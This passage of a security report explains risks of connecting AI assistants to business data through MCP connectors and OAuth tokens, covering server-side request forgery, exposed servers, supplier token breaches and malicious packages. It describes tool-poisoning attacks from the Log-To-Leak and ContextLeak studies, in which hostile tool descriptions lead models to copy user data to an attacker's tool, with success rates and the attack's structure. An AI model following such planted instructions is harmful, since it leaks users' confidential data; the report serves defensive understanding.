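The view shows the same rows to everyone who uses the assistant. If each salesperson should see only certain customers, the database needs the identity of the person asking. Vivek advises taking the identity from the person's login and having the connector's software pass it to the database. If the model supplies the name instead, a hidden instruction can make it supply someone else's. The identity must also expire at the end of each transaction, because connectors often reuse database connections and the next person could otherwise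 inherit it. A small firm may find it simpler to set up two connections, with one account for the sales staff and another for the bookkeeper. Row-level rules also need testing with any view, since a PostgreSQL view normally reads the table with the view owner's permissions, and the rules may not apply to that owner.

Some connectors add their own limits. Microsoft (2026) describes one for SQL databases that exposes only the tables, views and fields listed for each role. However, its getting-started example allows anonymous callers to perform any action on a table called Customers. A firm that copied the example without changing that line would grant anonymous callers the same permissions on its own Customers table.

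### Search indexes built from internal records

An account with limited permissions protects the database, but not any copy of the data that the firm keeps elsewhere, such as a search index. SQL suits questions about amounts and dates, but for a question such as "which customers have complained about late deliveries?", developers often build an index of text copied from the records. The index stores each passage with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that software can find the passages closest in meaning to the question.

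The software that builds the index often reads the records through an account with broad access. Like a synchronised copy of a drive, the index can lag behind the original, and it may have no access restrictions. The firm could remove bank details from the assistant's view and still find them in answers, because last month's index included the whole table.

Akamai found that a connector for Alibaba's database service let anyone who could reach it search an index without logging in. The index described the structure of the database, such as the names of its tables, but not customer records. That information would help an intruder decide what to steal. Alibaba declined to fix the problem, so firms that use the connector have to block outside access themselves.

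The simplest precaution is to build the index with the limited account, reading only from the view, so that the index never receives the bank details. If people need different levels of access, the search software should filter passages by the user's identity before any text reaches the model. Asking the model to leave out restricted passages afterwards brings back the problem of relying on its judgement.

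### Connectors that call internal addresses

Many firms keep their databases on a private network, where a firewall blocks connections from outside. A connector inside that network can reach systems that an outsider cannot. In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets the connector to send a request to an internal address.

If a connector has a tool that fetches any web address the model supplies, a hidden instruction could cause the model to fetch the settings page of the firm's accounts server. The connector would send the request from inside the network, so the firewall would not stop it, and the page would enter the model's context. On a rented cloud server, attackers often target the metadata service, an internal address that can issue temporary credentials for the firm's cloud account.

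Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five organisations had fixed flaws of this type by October 2026: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. The researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had reported all five.

Google's flaw was in MCP Toolbox for Databases, which can also send requests to web services. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540*, from the US vulnerability database, explains that the software cleaned up the user's input but did not properly control redirects. A request to an apparently acceptable address could therefore be redirected to a different one. OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.0 out of 10. Google added lists of allowed and blocked network addresses and a guard against DNS rebinding, in which a domain name leads to a harmless address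 during the check and an internal one when the request is sent.

JPMorgan's connector had two tools for fetching documents, but only one checked each domain against a list of permitted sites. The other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the connector from an AWS project that did not fetch addresses supplied by the caller.

Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code would make the same mistake. The five repairs fit that prediction, but they don't show how common the flaw is, because the researcher was looking for it. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 internet-facing MCP servers and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, including request forgery and SQL injection. In one case, a request aimed at Amazon's metadata service took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. The delay suggests that the server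 tried to contact the service, but does not show that it obtained credentials.

An attacker can also use an employee's browser to reach a connector on the private network. GitLab's *CVE-2026-9739* (2026) reports that an older connection method in Google's toolbox was vulnerable to DNS rebinding. In this attack, the employee visits a hostile web page, the attacker points the page's domain name at the connector's internal address, and the browser sends the page's requests there. A connector therefore needs a login even on a private network.

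### MCP servers open to the internet

Some connectors are reachable without any of these tricks, because their owners have put them on the public internet. Recent counts differ widely:

| Source | Date | Servers counted | What it found about access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 6 May 2026 | Over 21,000 | In its April data, 11,379 of 12,520 listed at least one tool to the scanner |
| Zhou and colleagues | May 2026 | 7,973 | 40.55% had no authentication |
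| Padilla | July 2026 | 640, of which 414 tested | 91.8% of those tested lacked OAuth |
| Aleinikov | December 2026 | 8,774 in one directory | 53% had no authentication |

The highest count, 21,000 services, comes from Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*. Censys, which scans the internet for exposed systems, had found 12,520 on 28 April, four days after it began looking, so much of the increase over the following week may reflect better coverage. Trend Micro's *Cloud ist das neue Schlachtfeld für MCP-Sicherheit* found only 1,467 exposed servers, but that was three times as many as the security company's first scan had found a few months earlier.

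The percentages measure different things too. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 29% of servers used a fixed key or token. Such servers lack OAuth but still require a credential, so Padilla's 91.8% does not mean that nearly every server was open to anyone. Aleinikov's 2026 *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* gives the newest figure, but it covers a single directory. In the two direct measurements of missing authentication, roughly two-fifths to half of servers had none.

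Many open servers hold nothing private. Most of those in a random selection examined by Zhou and colleagues were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's customer management system meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

Censys found 1,056 exposed services whose tools appeared to offer direct database queries, and many advertised the ability to run any SQL command. It judged this from the tools' names without running them, so some may not have been connected to a real database.

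A connector's default settings can expose it to the public internet. Before version 2.0.0, the connector for the Apache Pinot database, with web access turned on, accepted requests on every network address of its computer and required no login. Anyone could query the database if the connector ran on a cloud server with no firewall rule, while an office firewall might limit access to colleagues.

A small firm cannot count on such a server going unnoticed. *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) examines two weeks of logs from one small web host with a few low-traffic sites. Clients at 49 network addresses tried to open an MCP session, although the host had never run an MCP server. Other requests were attempts to find a tool that fetches a supplied web address and use it to get credentials from Google's metadata service.

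## Access tokens and the companies that store them

The people who sent those requests wanted credentials, which would let them skip the AI tool and go straight to the data. An OAuth access token allows this because it works for whoever holds it. Users enter a password and a second factor, such as a code from a phone, only at login, so a thief who has copied the token needs neither.

Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security, a company that finds and monitors such connections, slightly overstates the danger when he says in Petri's *Why OAuth Blind Spots Keep Putting SaaS Supply Chains at Risk* that once someone holds the token, "it's game over". According to the same article, the login company Okta blocked the use of stolen tokens in 2025 because it accepted connections to its Salesforce data only from known network addresses. Most firms have no such restriction, and it works only if the AI supplier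 connects from fixed addresses.

Access tokens usually expire after about an hour, so a refresh token, which can obtain new ones, is more useful to a thief. Google requires an application on a supplier's server to have its own secret, which makes a refresh token stolen without it less useful. But an intruder on that server may find both, or may use the supplier's software to make the requests.

### What a password change does

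*The modern attack chain*, written by the email security company Material and published by Help Net Security, states that stolen tokens survive password resets and never expire. This is true of only some tokens.

Whether changing a Google password cancels an application's tokens depends on their scope. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, a new password cancels both the access and refresh tokens of applications that can read the user's mail, except those built on Apps Script, Google's own scripting system. Nylas' *Why do Google accounts with `calendar` scopes aren't turning invalid*, a support page for developers, confirms that a token for the calendar alone stays valid. A token for Drive files alone should too, since Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026) lists password changes as a cause of failure only for refresh tokens that include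 Gmail scopes. Such a token expires if nobody uses it for six months.

Whether a Microsoft refresh token still works after a password change depends on where the application runs and who changes the password. Most hosted AI tools are what Microsoft calls confidential clients, which are applications that run on a server and can store a secret securely. Their refresh tokens keep working when users change their own passwords or reset forgotten ones. The tokens stop working if an administrator resets the password in the Microsoft 365 or Entra admin centre, but not in the Azure portal.

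These refresh tokens last 90 days by default, and each use produces a new one, so an assistant that runs every week never has to ask the user to log in again. Microsoft does not cancel the old token when it issues the new one. A stolen copy therefore keeps working after the supplier's software has switched to a newer token, and the thief can renew the copy the same way.

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm uses Microsoft 365 and hears that an AI supplier has lost its customers' tokens. The bookkeeper changes the password within minutes, but the thief can still read the mail. Someone has to revoke the refresh tokens, and even then the thief can keep reading until the current access token expires. *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that nobody can revoke a Microsoft 365 access token once Microsoft has issued it. By default the token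 lasts one hour, which is long enough to download a lot of mail.

### Why suppliers keep tokens

An automation may process invoices at two in the morning, when the bookkeeper isn't there to log in, so its supplier needs a credential that works without the user present. In its documentation, Google tells developers of server applications to store one such credential, the refresh token, for future use. Over time, the supplier collects a long-lived token for every connection of every customer.

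Storing tokens for many customers makes a supplier a better target than any one of them. Suppose a supplier stores mail tokens for 2,000 small firms and is fifty times harder to break into than one of those firms. An attacker could still do forty times as much damage for the same effort by attacking the supplier.

*Two questions every security review asks us* (O'Leary, 2026) describes how Composio, a company that stores connections for developers of AI tools, protects access tokens. Composio encrypts each token, keeps the master key in a separate Amazon service, and decrypts the token only for the duration of one call. The language model never sees the token, so hidden text in an email cannot make the model reveal it.

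Encryption of this kind protects the tokens if someone steals a copy of the database. It helps much less against an intruder who controls the software that makes the calls, because that software must be able to decrypt the tokens. Composio also offers a set-up in which customers hold the encryption keys in their own cloud accounts and can disable every credential at once. This option suits a software company better than a firm where an office manager is in charge of security.

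### Vercel and Context.ai

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. In April 2026, it disclosed a break-in that had begun at Context.ai, a small AI company with which Vercel had no contract. In June 2025, Context.ai had launched an office suite with AI agents that could build documents and act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's Google Workspace settings appear to have permitted.

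In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud account. It hired the security company CrowdStrike, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the office suite. A month later, after receiving information from Vercel and investigating further, it concluded that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. The company had shut down the servers too late to prevent the theft.

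Vercel (2026) gives the rest of the chain in its security bulletin:

1. The attacker used the access gained through Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account.
2. That account gave the attacker entry to the employee's Vercel account.
3. From there, the attacker moved into one of Vercel's environments and through its internal systems.
4. The attacker listed and decrypted customers' environment variables that the customers had not marked as "sensitive".

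Developers often keep database passwords and API keys in environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs. In Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026), Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, says the company encrypts all environment variables in storage. But the attacker had got into Vercel systems that could decrypt any variable the customer had not marked as sensitive.

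Context.ai says the attacker used a stolen token to get into Vercel's Google Workspace, while Vercel says the attacker took over an account. A token with broad scopes can read and change a great deal, but it is not the same as a login, and neither company's statement explains how the attacker got from the token to control of the account. Trend Micro (2026) traces the incident further back, to password-stealing malware at Context.ai in about February, which neither statement mentions.

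Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later added a few more accounts. It also warned that the theft at Context.ai could have affected hundreds of users across many organisations, and published the Context.ai application's identifier so that administrators elsewhere could search for it. The customers whose passwords leaked had probably never heard of Context.ai, and they could not have found it by reviewing their own connections because the grant belonged to someone at Vercel.

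Vercel advised customers to replace exposed secrets before deleting a project or account. A stolen database password still gives access to the database after the project that used it is deleted.

### Composio

A month after Vercel's disclosure, an attacker broke into Composio. According to the company's bulletin (Composio, 2026), the attacker used a language model to generate many combinations of attacks and tried them until one gave a foothold in an internal AI tool, which Composio used to monitor its systems and report broken connectors. The attacker used this tool to gain greater access to the automated systems that repair connectors, then registered malicious tool definitions in the sandbox where Composio runs its customers' tool calls. Eventually the attacker could run any code in that sandbox.

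The bulletin does not specify whether the foothold came from hidden text or an ordinary software flaw. In either case, Composio had given an AI tool that reads error reports a path to systems that can make changes, and that path led to customers' credentials.

The attacker obtained tokens for 5,001 GitHub connections and 12 Gmail connections, plus a handful for other services, some of them Composio's own test accounts. Composio puts the total at about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies that it was holding roughly 1.7 million. It is reassuring that the attacker reached such a small share, but less reassuring that one company stores so many connections.

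A cache that the attacker "likely had access to" also held 5,241 API keys that customers used to access Composio. A thief could have used one to make calls through that customer's connected accounts without the underlying tokens. Composio revoked these keys, then deleted every key created before the night of 22 May, which interrupted the products of customers who had not yet replaced theirs.

*The Composio Breach* (Kapoor, 2026) attributes the breach to one stolen Gmail token that opened "10,242 doors". That number is the sum of 5,001 and 5,241, so it includes keys that the attacker may never have copied. The bulletin reports that the attacker gained a foothold in the monitoring tool and used stolen Gmail tokens to get into auxiliary systems.

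Many of the people affected had no direct relationship with Composio. Someone using the AI agent product Hyperagent might connect a GitHub account without realising that another company would hold the token. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) states that the breach did not touch Hyperagent's own systems, but this did not protect users whose tokens were stored elsewhere. Mintlify, which makes software for publishing documentation, notified its affected customers and ended its integrations with Composio. Context.ai's office suite also relied on an outside service for its agents' actions. Firms checking an AI supplier's security should therefore ask which company stores the tokens.

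By September, Composio had stopped returning stored tokens to its customers' software, according to O'Leary, and it kept only hashes of its API keys, from which nobody can recover the originals. These changes remove two ways of collecting credentials in bulk, but the software that makes the calls still has to decrypt the tokens.

### Thefts from sales software

Any company that connects to its customers' accounts can lose tokens in this way, whether or not it sells AI. Salesloft, a sales software company, owned Drift, a website chatbot that passed enquiries to customers' records in Salesforce. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* (2025) reports that an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's Amazon environment and took the tokens for customers' integrations.

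Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that, from 8 to 18 August, the attacker exported large amounts of data from Salesforce customers and searched it for passwords and cloud access keys. The attacker used genuine access tokens, and Salesforce had no flaw. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

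When Salesloft first warned customers on 20 August, it asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention stolen tokens, according to Krebs on Security's *The Ongoing Fallout from a Breach at AI Chatbot Maker Salesloft* (2025). Eight days later, Google advised treating every token connected to Drift as compromised. Those included tokens for Slack, Google Workspace and OpenAI, so customers who had followed only Salesloft's original notice had left other connections open.

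The theft at Klue, which sells research on business competitors, was quicker. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) reports that on 11 June 2026 an attacker used a stolen GitHub token to add code to Klue's integration service. The code collected customers' access and refresh tokens. Because the attacker had changed the software that uses the tokens, encrypting them in storage would not necessarily have protected them. Salesforce noticed suspicious activity and alerted Klue the next day. CrowdStrike could not determine how the attacker had obtained the GitHub token.

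FINRA, which regulates American brokers, reports in its *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) that the attackers downloaded customer records in bulk and demanded money from the victims. There were more than a dozen confirmed victims, including LastPass, Huntress and Recorded Future. These three all sell security products, so a firm's own security expertise evidently does not protect a token that another company holds.

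Attackers have also begun stealing the keys that customers use to pay for AI. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports thefts for "LLM-jacking", or running language models at someone else's expense. In October 2026, an attack on OpenCode Console, which manages users' keys for AI providers, left some users with charges of more than $1,000, according to *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (Global Security Mag, 2026). The damage was mostly financial, whereas a stolen mail token can give an attacker access to other accounts.

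### What one mailbox opens

Permission to read mail gives access to more than the consent screen shows, because other services use the inbox to check who someone is. Suppose the bookkeeper lets an assistant read mail but not send it, and a thief steals the token from the supplier. The thief enters the bookkeeper's address on the payroll service's login page, requests a sign-in link, uses the token to read the emailed link, and logs in to the payroll account.

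The result at each service depends on how it lets a user back in:

| Service | How the bookkeeper gets back in | Can the thief get in by reading mail? |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | Sign-in link by email | Yes |
| Website and domain name | Password reset by email | Yes |
| Office supplies account | Password reset and a code, both by email | Yes |
| Accounting software | Password reset by email, then a code from a phone app | No |
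| Bank | Approval in the bank's own app | No |

A single grant of mail access has therefore exposed the mailbox and three other accounts. The domain name account is the most dangerous of these, because whoever controls the domain can usually redirect the firm's incoming mail and could then request password resets for every employee. The phone app protects the accounting software only if the service does not also let someone remove the second factor by email.

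These accounts are easy to find. Blasco's company identifies the software a firm uses by searching mailboxes for automatic messages such as welcome emails, and a thief with the same access could run the same search. If the token also permits deleting mail, the thief can remove the reset messages before the bookkeeper sees them.

Composio's bulletin reports that the attacker used some Composio employees' Gmail tokens and sign-in links sent by email to get into auxiliary systems. Composio recommended turning off sign-in by email link for such systems. An attacker could have used the same method to get from the Vercel employee's mailbox to the Vercel account, though neither Vercel nor Context.ai reports that this happened.

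Cancelling the stolen token does not undo this damage. A thief who has set a new password at the website host can still log in there after losing access to the mail, so the firm also has to check any accounts whose passwords could be reset through the mailbox.

### Ending a grant

Most people would end a connection by pressing "disconnect" in the AI tool, but this may stop only the supplier's own use of the token. At Composio, according to O'Leary, deleting a connected account immediately prevents further calls through that connection. But Composio asks the connected service, such as Google, to cancel the token only if the developer has switched on an option that is off by default. Otherwise, a copy stolen earlier can keep working. After the breach, Composio's advice was "Rotate, don't just delete."

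A supplier may be unable to cancel a token even when it tries. After the breach, Composio found that it could not revoke just under 5% of its connections. Google refuses a supplier's request to revoke a token if a Workspace administrator approved the application for the organisation, or if the supplier has deleted or disabled the application's registration. In these cases the token still passes Google's validity check. A supplier that closes a product and deletes its registration may therefore be unable to cancel the tokens it used for requests, and the customer or its IT provider has to remove the application in the customer's admin console.

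Because an API key has no underlying authorization grant to withdraw, someone has to create a replacement at the service that issued the key and delete the old one.

| Action | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the connection in the AI tool | The supplier's own calls | A stolen copy of the token |
| Change the user's password | Most Google tokens with mail access | Google tokens for the calendar alone; Microsoft tokens on a supplier's server |
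| Revoke the refresh tokens at Microsoft | New access tokens | Access tokens already issued, by default for up to an hour |
| Remove the application in Google's admin console | The application's access to the firm's accounts | The thief's use of other accounts opened through the mailbox |
| Replace an API key at the service and delete the old one | Use of the old key | The thief's use of any other credentials found with it |

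From 1 February 2027, Google will require AI agents to access Workspace through its own MCP servers or command-line program, according to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026). Outside agents will need separate OAuth identifiers, so administrators can distinguish them from ordinary applications and revoke their access in the admin console. Google also plans to introduce approvals that expire after a set time, but has not announced a date.

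## Flaws and changes in connector software

Google's rule will probably push more agents towards MCP servers, which have the usual weaknesses of software. A developer can make a mistake in a server or publish one in order to steal. A connector that was safe when the firm approved it can also become unsafe if its packages change or its supplier adds new tools.

### The Mittwald breach

Mittwald, a German hosting company, ran an MCP server that let customers use its control panel, mStudio, through an AI assistant. *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026) reports that an attacker exploited a flaw in this server and compromised 56 customer projects, and that Mittwald did not notice for eight days.

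Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, published a timeline of the attack on 7 November 2026. The security engineer Marc David summarises it in English in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (2026). The attacker first tested the flaw on 21 October, while hosting companies were patching an unrelated flaw in PHP. Two days later the attacker began acting like an ordinary customer, registering test accounts and trying features between simple injection attempts. On 27 October the attacker opened another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later. Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour on 4 November and switched the MCP server off.

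The attacker had read session tokens, the strings that keep customers logged in after they enter a password. With each token, the attacker could open mStudio with that customer's rights and reach all of that customer's projects. For an agency, that could mean the websites of all its clients. Two-factor authentication did not prevent this access, just as it does not prevent the use of a stolen OAuth token.

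According to Mittwald, the breach affected only customers who had used the MCP server. But a business whose agency used the server could have its website in one of the 56 projects without having connected an AI tool itself.

Mittwald revoked the tokens, but this did not undo anything the attacker had already done with them. According to KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026), customers who had used the server since 27 October had to look for remote-login accounts that nobody on their side had created, replace the passwords stored in their projects for databases, mail accounts and outside services, and warn everyone else who worked on those projects.

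Meyer believes the attacker used AI tools, because only seconds passed between steps that would take a person much longer. Mittwald gave no other evidence, as Martin points out, and ordinary scripts also work at that speed.

Mittwald suffered another attack in the night before 12 November, this time through a flaw in its public website. It shut down mStudio and remote logins as a precaution and found no sign that anyone had reached its internal systems. It restored both the next day, but the MCP server stayed offline. Mittwald had still not disclosed what the original flaw was, or whether it was in the company's own code or in open-source MCP software. A flaw in the open-source software could also affect other companies' servers.

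### Shared code and careless set-up

Developers often build connectors with a software kit that handles the protocol, so one mistake in the kit can affect many connectors. On 20 October 2026, the MCP project published five security advisories for its official TypeScript kit. The most worrying flaw for a business could send one client's answers to another. Fixed versions exist, but KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) reports that for three of the five flaws, the update does nothing until the developer also changes the connector's code or settings. A supplier could therefore truthfully tell a customer that it had installed the update while its connector was still vulnerable.

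These flaws affect connections over the web. Most connectors that run on the user's computer communicate with the AI tool directly, so they aren't affected. The advisories came out the day before the attacker first tested Mittwald's server, which may be a coincidence.

A connector can also leak data between customers with no attacker involved. According to AuthZed, the project management company Asana discovered a bug in its MCP server in June 2025 that could have shown one organisation's projects and tasks to another.

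Other failures come from how someone installs a connector. Pluto Security's *How We Made a GitLab MCP Server Hand Us Its Own Access* examines the most popular community-written connector for GitLab, where programmers store code. In the set-up it describes, the connector accepts requests on every network address of its computer and requires no login. It also keeps the owner's GitLab token, which allows changes to every project, unencrypted in its environment variables. An attacker on the same network can open a session, use one of the connector's own tools to read those variables, and copy private code with the token.

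Either mistake alone would do less harm, because a login requirement would keep the stranger out and removing the stored token would leave less to steal. Trend Micro recommends that the AI tool pass on the individual user's token, so that each request runs with that user's permissions.

Estimates of how common such flaws are depend on where researchers look. Akamai reviewed about 300 official MCP servers with an automated, AI-supported tool and found vulnerabilities in three connectors, those for Apache Pinot, Apache Doris and Alibaba's database service. The review covered only how the servers interact with the systems behind them, so the low count doesn't rule out other kinds of flaws. Padilla found 68 vulnerabilities in 414 servers by probing machines on the open internet, many of which may be experiments. Neither group is a fair sample of what a small firm would install.

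### Connectors built to steal

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server in the wild. Austria's CERT.at relayed the warning in its *Tageszusammenfassung* (2025). The package, postmark-mcp, let AI tools send messages through the email service Postmark. According to Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem*, version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent the developer a hidden copy of every outgoing message.

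A firm that had read the code of an earlier version would not have found that line. A better model would not have prevented the theft either, because the model had no part in it beyond calling the connector, which sent the message.

The package had about 1,500 downloads a week, according to ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*. BeyondMachines lists invoices, API keys and password-reset emails among the exposed mail. If a firm used the connector to send password-reset emails to its customers, the package's developer received links that could open those customers' accounts.

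Thieves have also copied genuine connectors. According to UpGuard, the operators of SmartLoader, an established malware operation, spent three months building five fake GitHub accounts with AI-generated personas. The accounts copied one another's projects to look like an active community. In February 2026 the operators submitted an altered connector for the Oura Ring, a health tracker, to a legitimate registry of MCP servers. It worked like the original while a hidden program collected browser passwords, cloud session tokens and SSH keys. A buyer who tested the connector and looked for signs that other developers used it would have found nothing wrong.

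### Descriptions that steer the model

Whoever writes a connector's tool descriptions can use them to influence what the model does with other connectors, even if the connector's code is harmless. This is possible because the AI tool puts every connector's tool descriptions into the model's context. Researchers call this attack tool poisoning.

Suppose the bookkeeper adds a free exchange-rate connector that has no access to the shared drive. One of its tool descriptions includes an instruction for the model to log each finished task with another of the connector's tools, supposedly for compliance. When the bookkeeper asks for the invoice summary, the model reads the invoices through the drive's connector and, just before answering, sends the question, the invoice text and its summary to the exchange-rate connector as a log entry. MCP is designed to keep one server from seeing into another,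 but here the model passes the data from one to the other.

*Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this attack works. The paper writes a normal run as ⟨t₁, …, tₖ, r⟩, where t₁ to tₖ are the tool calls that the task needs and r is the answer. A successful attack produces ⟨t₁, …, tₖ, L, r⟩, where L is an extra call to the attacker's logging tool. The attacker's description has four parts: when to make the call, which tool to use, a formal reason, and a warning that the step is compulsory.

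The team gave four models 555 requests involving five connectors: GitHub, PayPal, the map service Mapbox, a market data service and a browser controller. It repeated the attack with five wordings and averaged the results.

| Model | Connectors with valid tool calls | Runs with the extra call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 63% to 86%, depending on the connector |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5 | 85% to 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 96% to 100% |
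| GPT-5 | 3 | 100% |

GPT-5 could not produce valid calls for the other two connectors, so the absence of leaks there does not show that it resisted the attack. When the attack succeeded, the log correctly captured between 77% and 96% of four items: the user's request, the name of the server that handled it, that server's response and the model's answer. In most combinations, the model finished about as many tasks as it did without the attack, so a user judging by its answers would have had no reason to suspect one.

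With GPT-4o and the GitHub connector, a description that only directed the model to the logging tool succeeded at most 12.4% of the time. Adding the other three parts raised this to 66.8%.

All four models date from 2024 or 2025. Newer models resist instructions hidden in files and web pages much better, but this resistance may not fully extend to tool descriptions, which a model has to follow to some extent to use a tool. Hu and colleagues also reproduced the attack in two finished products, Cursor with GPT-5.1 and Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in one configuration each. The attack works only if the user has enabled the hostile connector, and it fails if the AI tool asks for approval and the user refuses.

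Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextLeak*, trained a language model to write the hostile descriptions. The goal was to make an agent choose the attacker's tool over the honest ones and pass its context to that tool as input. Each trial description earned a reward R:

- R = 0 if the agent did not choose the tool.
- R = 1 + (similarity + length match) / 2 if it did.

Similarity is 1 minus the share of words someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the tool's input into the real context. The length match falls below 1 as the lengths of the input and the context diverge. If the agent passes 90 words of a 100-word context in order, similarity is 0.9, the length match is about 0.72 by the team's formula, and the reward is about 1.81 out of 2. Training on 800 simulated users pushed the model towards descriptions that scored well on both measures.

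The trained model learned to present the tool as a normal first step that needs the full conversation to work correctly. When the attack targeted the user's request, agents running on the small open model Qwen-3-8B chose the hostile tool for 92% of test users, and agents on GPT-5.1 did so for 71%. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it from a set of 20 tools in 22 of 100 cases, compared with the five expected from random choice. This lower rate may be partly due to the larger number of competing tools, since the other agents had only three to five legitimate ones.

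A hostile connector that runs on its publisher's own servers may contain no malicious code to detect, because the publisher can just keep what the model sends.

Scanning the tool descriptions did not work well in either study. Jia and colleagues tried four detectors, one made specifically for MCP, and each missed at least 97% of the hostile tools. One detector in the *Log-To-Leak* tests missed all 100 hostile descriptions. Another caught 91 but also flagged 136 of 159 harmless ones. Honest descriptions also include instructions on when and how to use a tool, so a scanner has difficulty telling them from hostile ones by wording alone.

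Training a model to resist injection looks somewhat more promising. Two such methods reduced the share of users for whom an older Llama model chose the hostile tool from 43% to 8% and 10%. Jia and colleagues attribute most of this drop to damage to the model's general ability to use tools. That seems too harsh, since correct choices fell only from 18% to 15% and 17%. The inputs the model wrote did also get worse, however, and results from a model that picks the right tool less than a fifth of the time are a poor guide to current products.

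### Packages that go stale or shift

Many local MCP servers are packages from a public registry, and their start-up command may fetch the newest version each time. Someone who had set up postmark-mcp this way could have received version 1.0.16 without doing anything.

Pinning a connector to one exact version prevents such surprises in the connector itself, but it doesn't necessarily fix the versions of its dependencies, the other packages it relies on. Suppose version 2.1 of a connector accepts any 4.x release of a library. A computer that installs the connector on Monday may get release 4.3 of the library, and one that installs it on Friday may get 4.4, even though both pinned the connector to version 2.1. If the connector has ten such dependencies and each has a new release once a month, the combination changes about every three days. A lock file, which records the exact version of every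 dependency, prevents this if the developer supplies one and the installation uses it.

Pinning also keeps old flaws in place. Anyone who pinned Anthropic's filesystem server before July 2025 kept both flaws in its folder check. Even an unpinned package can become outdated when its author stops maintaining it, as Anthropic did with its PostgreSQL connector. An agent that can install software may choose such a package because old tutorials still recommend it.

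A small firm therefore has to choose between installing updates it has not checked and missing fixes. Automatic updates are probably safer for a connector from a large, established supplier. If a single unknown developer wrote the connector, the postmark-mcp case is a reason to wait before installing each update, but someone then has to watch for security fixes.

### Approved connectors that change

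With a remote connector, the customer usually cannot pin a version, because the supplier changes the program on its own servers and every customer gets the new version.

PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked the connectors offered inside the two assistants from mid-May to the end of June 2026. Of 2,517 connectors, 931 (37%) changed in some way. They gained 1,686 tools between them, and their suppliers rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions. Some of the best-known ones changed most:

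| Connector | Tools at the start | Tools at the end | What the change added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropbox | 8 | 24 | Seven more tools that can write, and the first four marked as destructive |
| Slack | 14 | 32 | Creating channels, inviting people, editing and deleting messages |
| Miro (in Claude) | 5 | 31 | Creating boards and documents, deleting items |
| Google Drive | 35 | 47 | Deleting, sharing, uploading and overwriting files |

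PromptArmor sells monitoring for such changes, and its headline makes them sound more frequent than they are. Nine minutes is the average gap between changes across all connectors combined. Spread evenly, that is one change per connector about every 16 days, and most connectors did not change at all. Many of the changes were harmless, such as a clearer description. Only 21 connectors went from read-only to being able to create, edit or delete data.

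However, those few matter a great deal. Suppose the bookkeeper's firm approved a drive connector because it could only read files, and nothing else in the assistant could send data out. If the supplier then adds a tool for sharing files, the assistant can send data out without the firm having changed anything, and it meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft.

The firm's original OAuth grant limits some of these changes. A new tool that needs a wider scope should fail until the user approves that scope. But if the grant already included write access, perhaps because the supplier had requested more than it needed, a new tool that writes data can work immediately. PromptArmor reports that such changes rarely come with a notice or a new consent request.

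It also counts 86 new permission scopes, though some of the increase may only mean that the listing had become more complete. For example, Dropbox's connector supposedly went from no scopes to eight, yet it could hardly have worked with a private account without any.

During the same weeks, ChatGPT began to let connectors put general instructions in the model's context alongside their tool descriptions. By the end of June, 283 connectors did so, most of them to help the model use the connector properly. The connector for a product called Aleph, however, directed the model to submit feedback whenever a tool gave a wrong or incomplete result, and the feedback could contain the data the user was working on. Aleph's purpose appears innocent, but the mechanism is close to that of *Log-To-Leak*, because text from a supplier causes a call that the user never requested. This is another reason scanners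 struggle to tell hostile text from ordinary product design.

Even a firm with only a few connectors should expect such changes. If each of five connectors independently has a 37% chance of changing within six weeks, the chance that none of them changes is 0.63⁵, or about 10%.

### A second AI service behind the connector

A connector can also pass data to an AI company that the customer has never considered. When someone connects Claude to Zoom and searches for a past meeting, the search goes to Zoom, which may then pass it to one of twelve outside AI suppliers to answer it.

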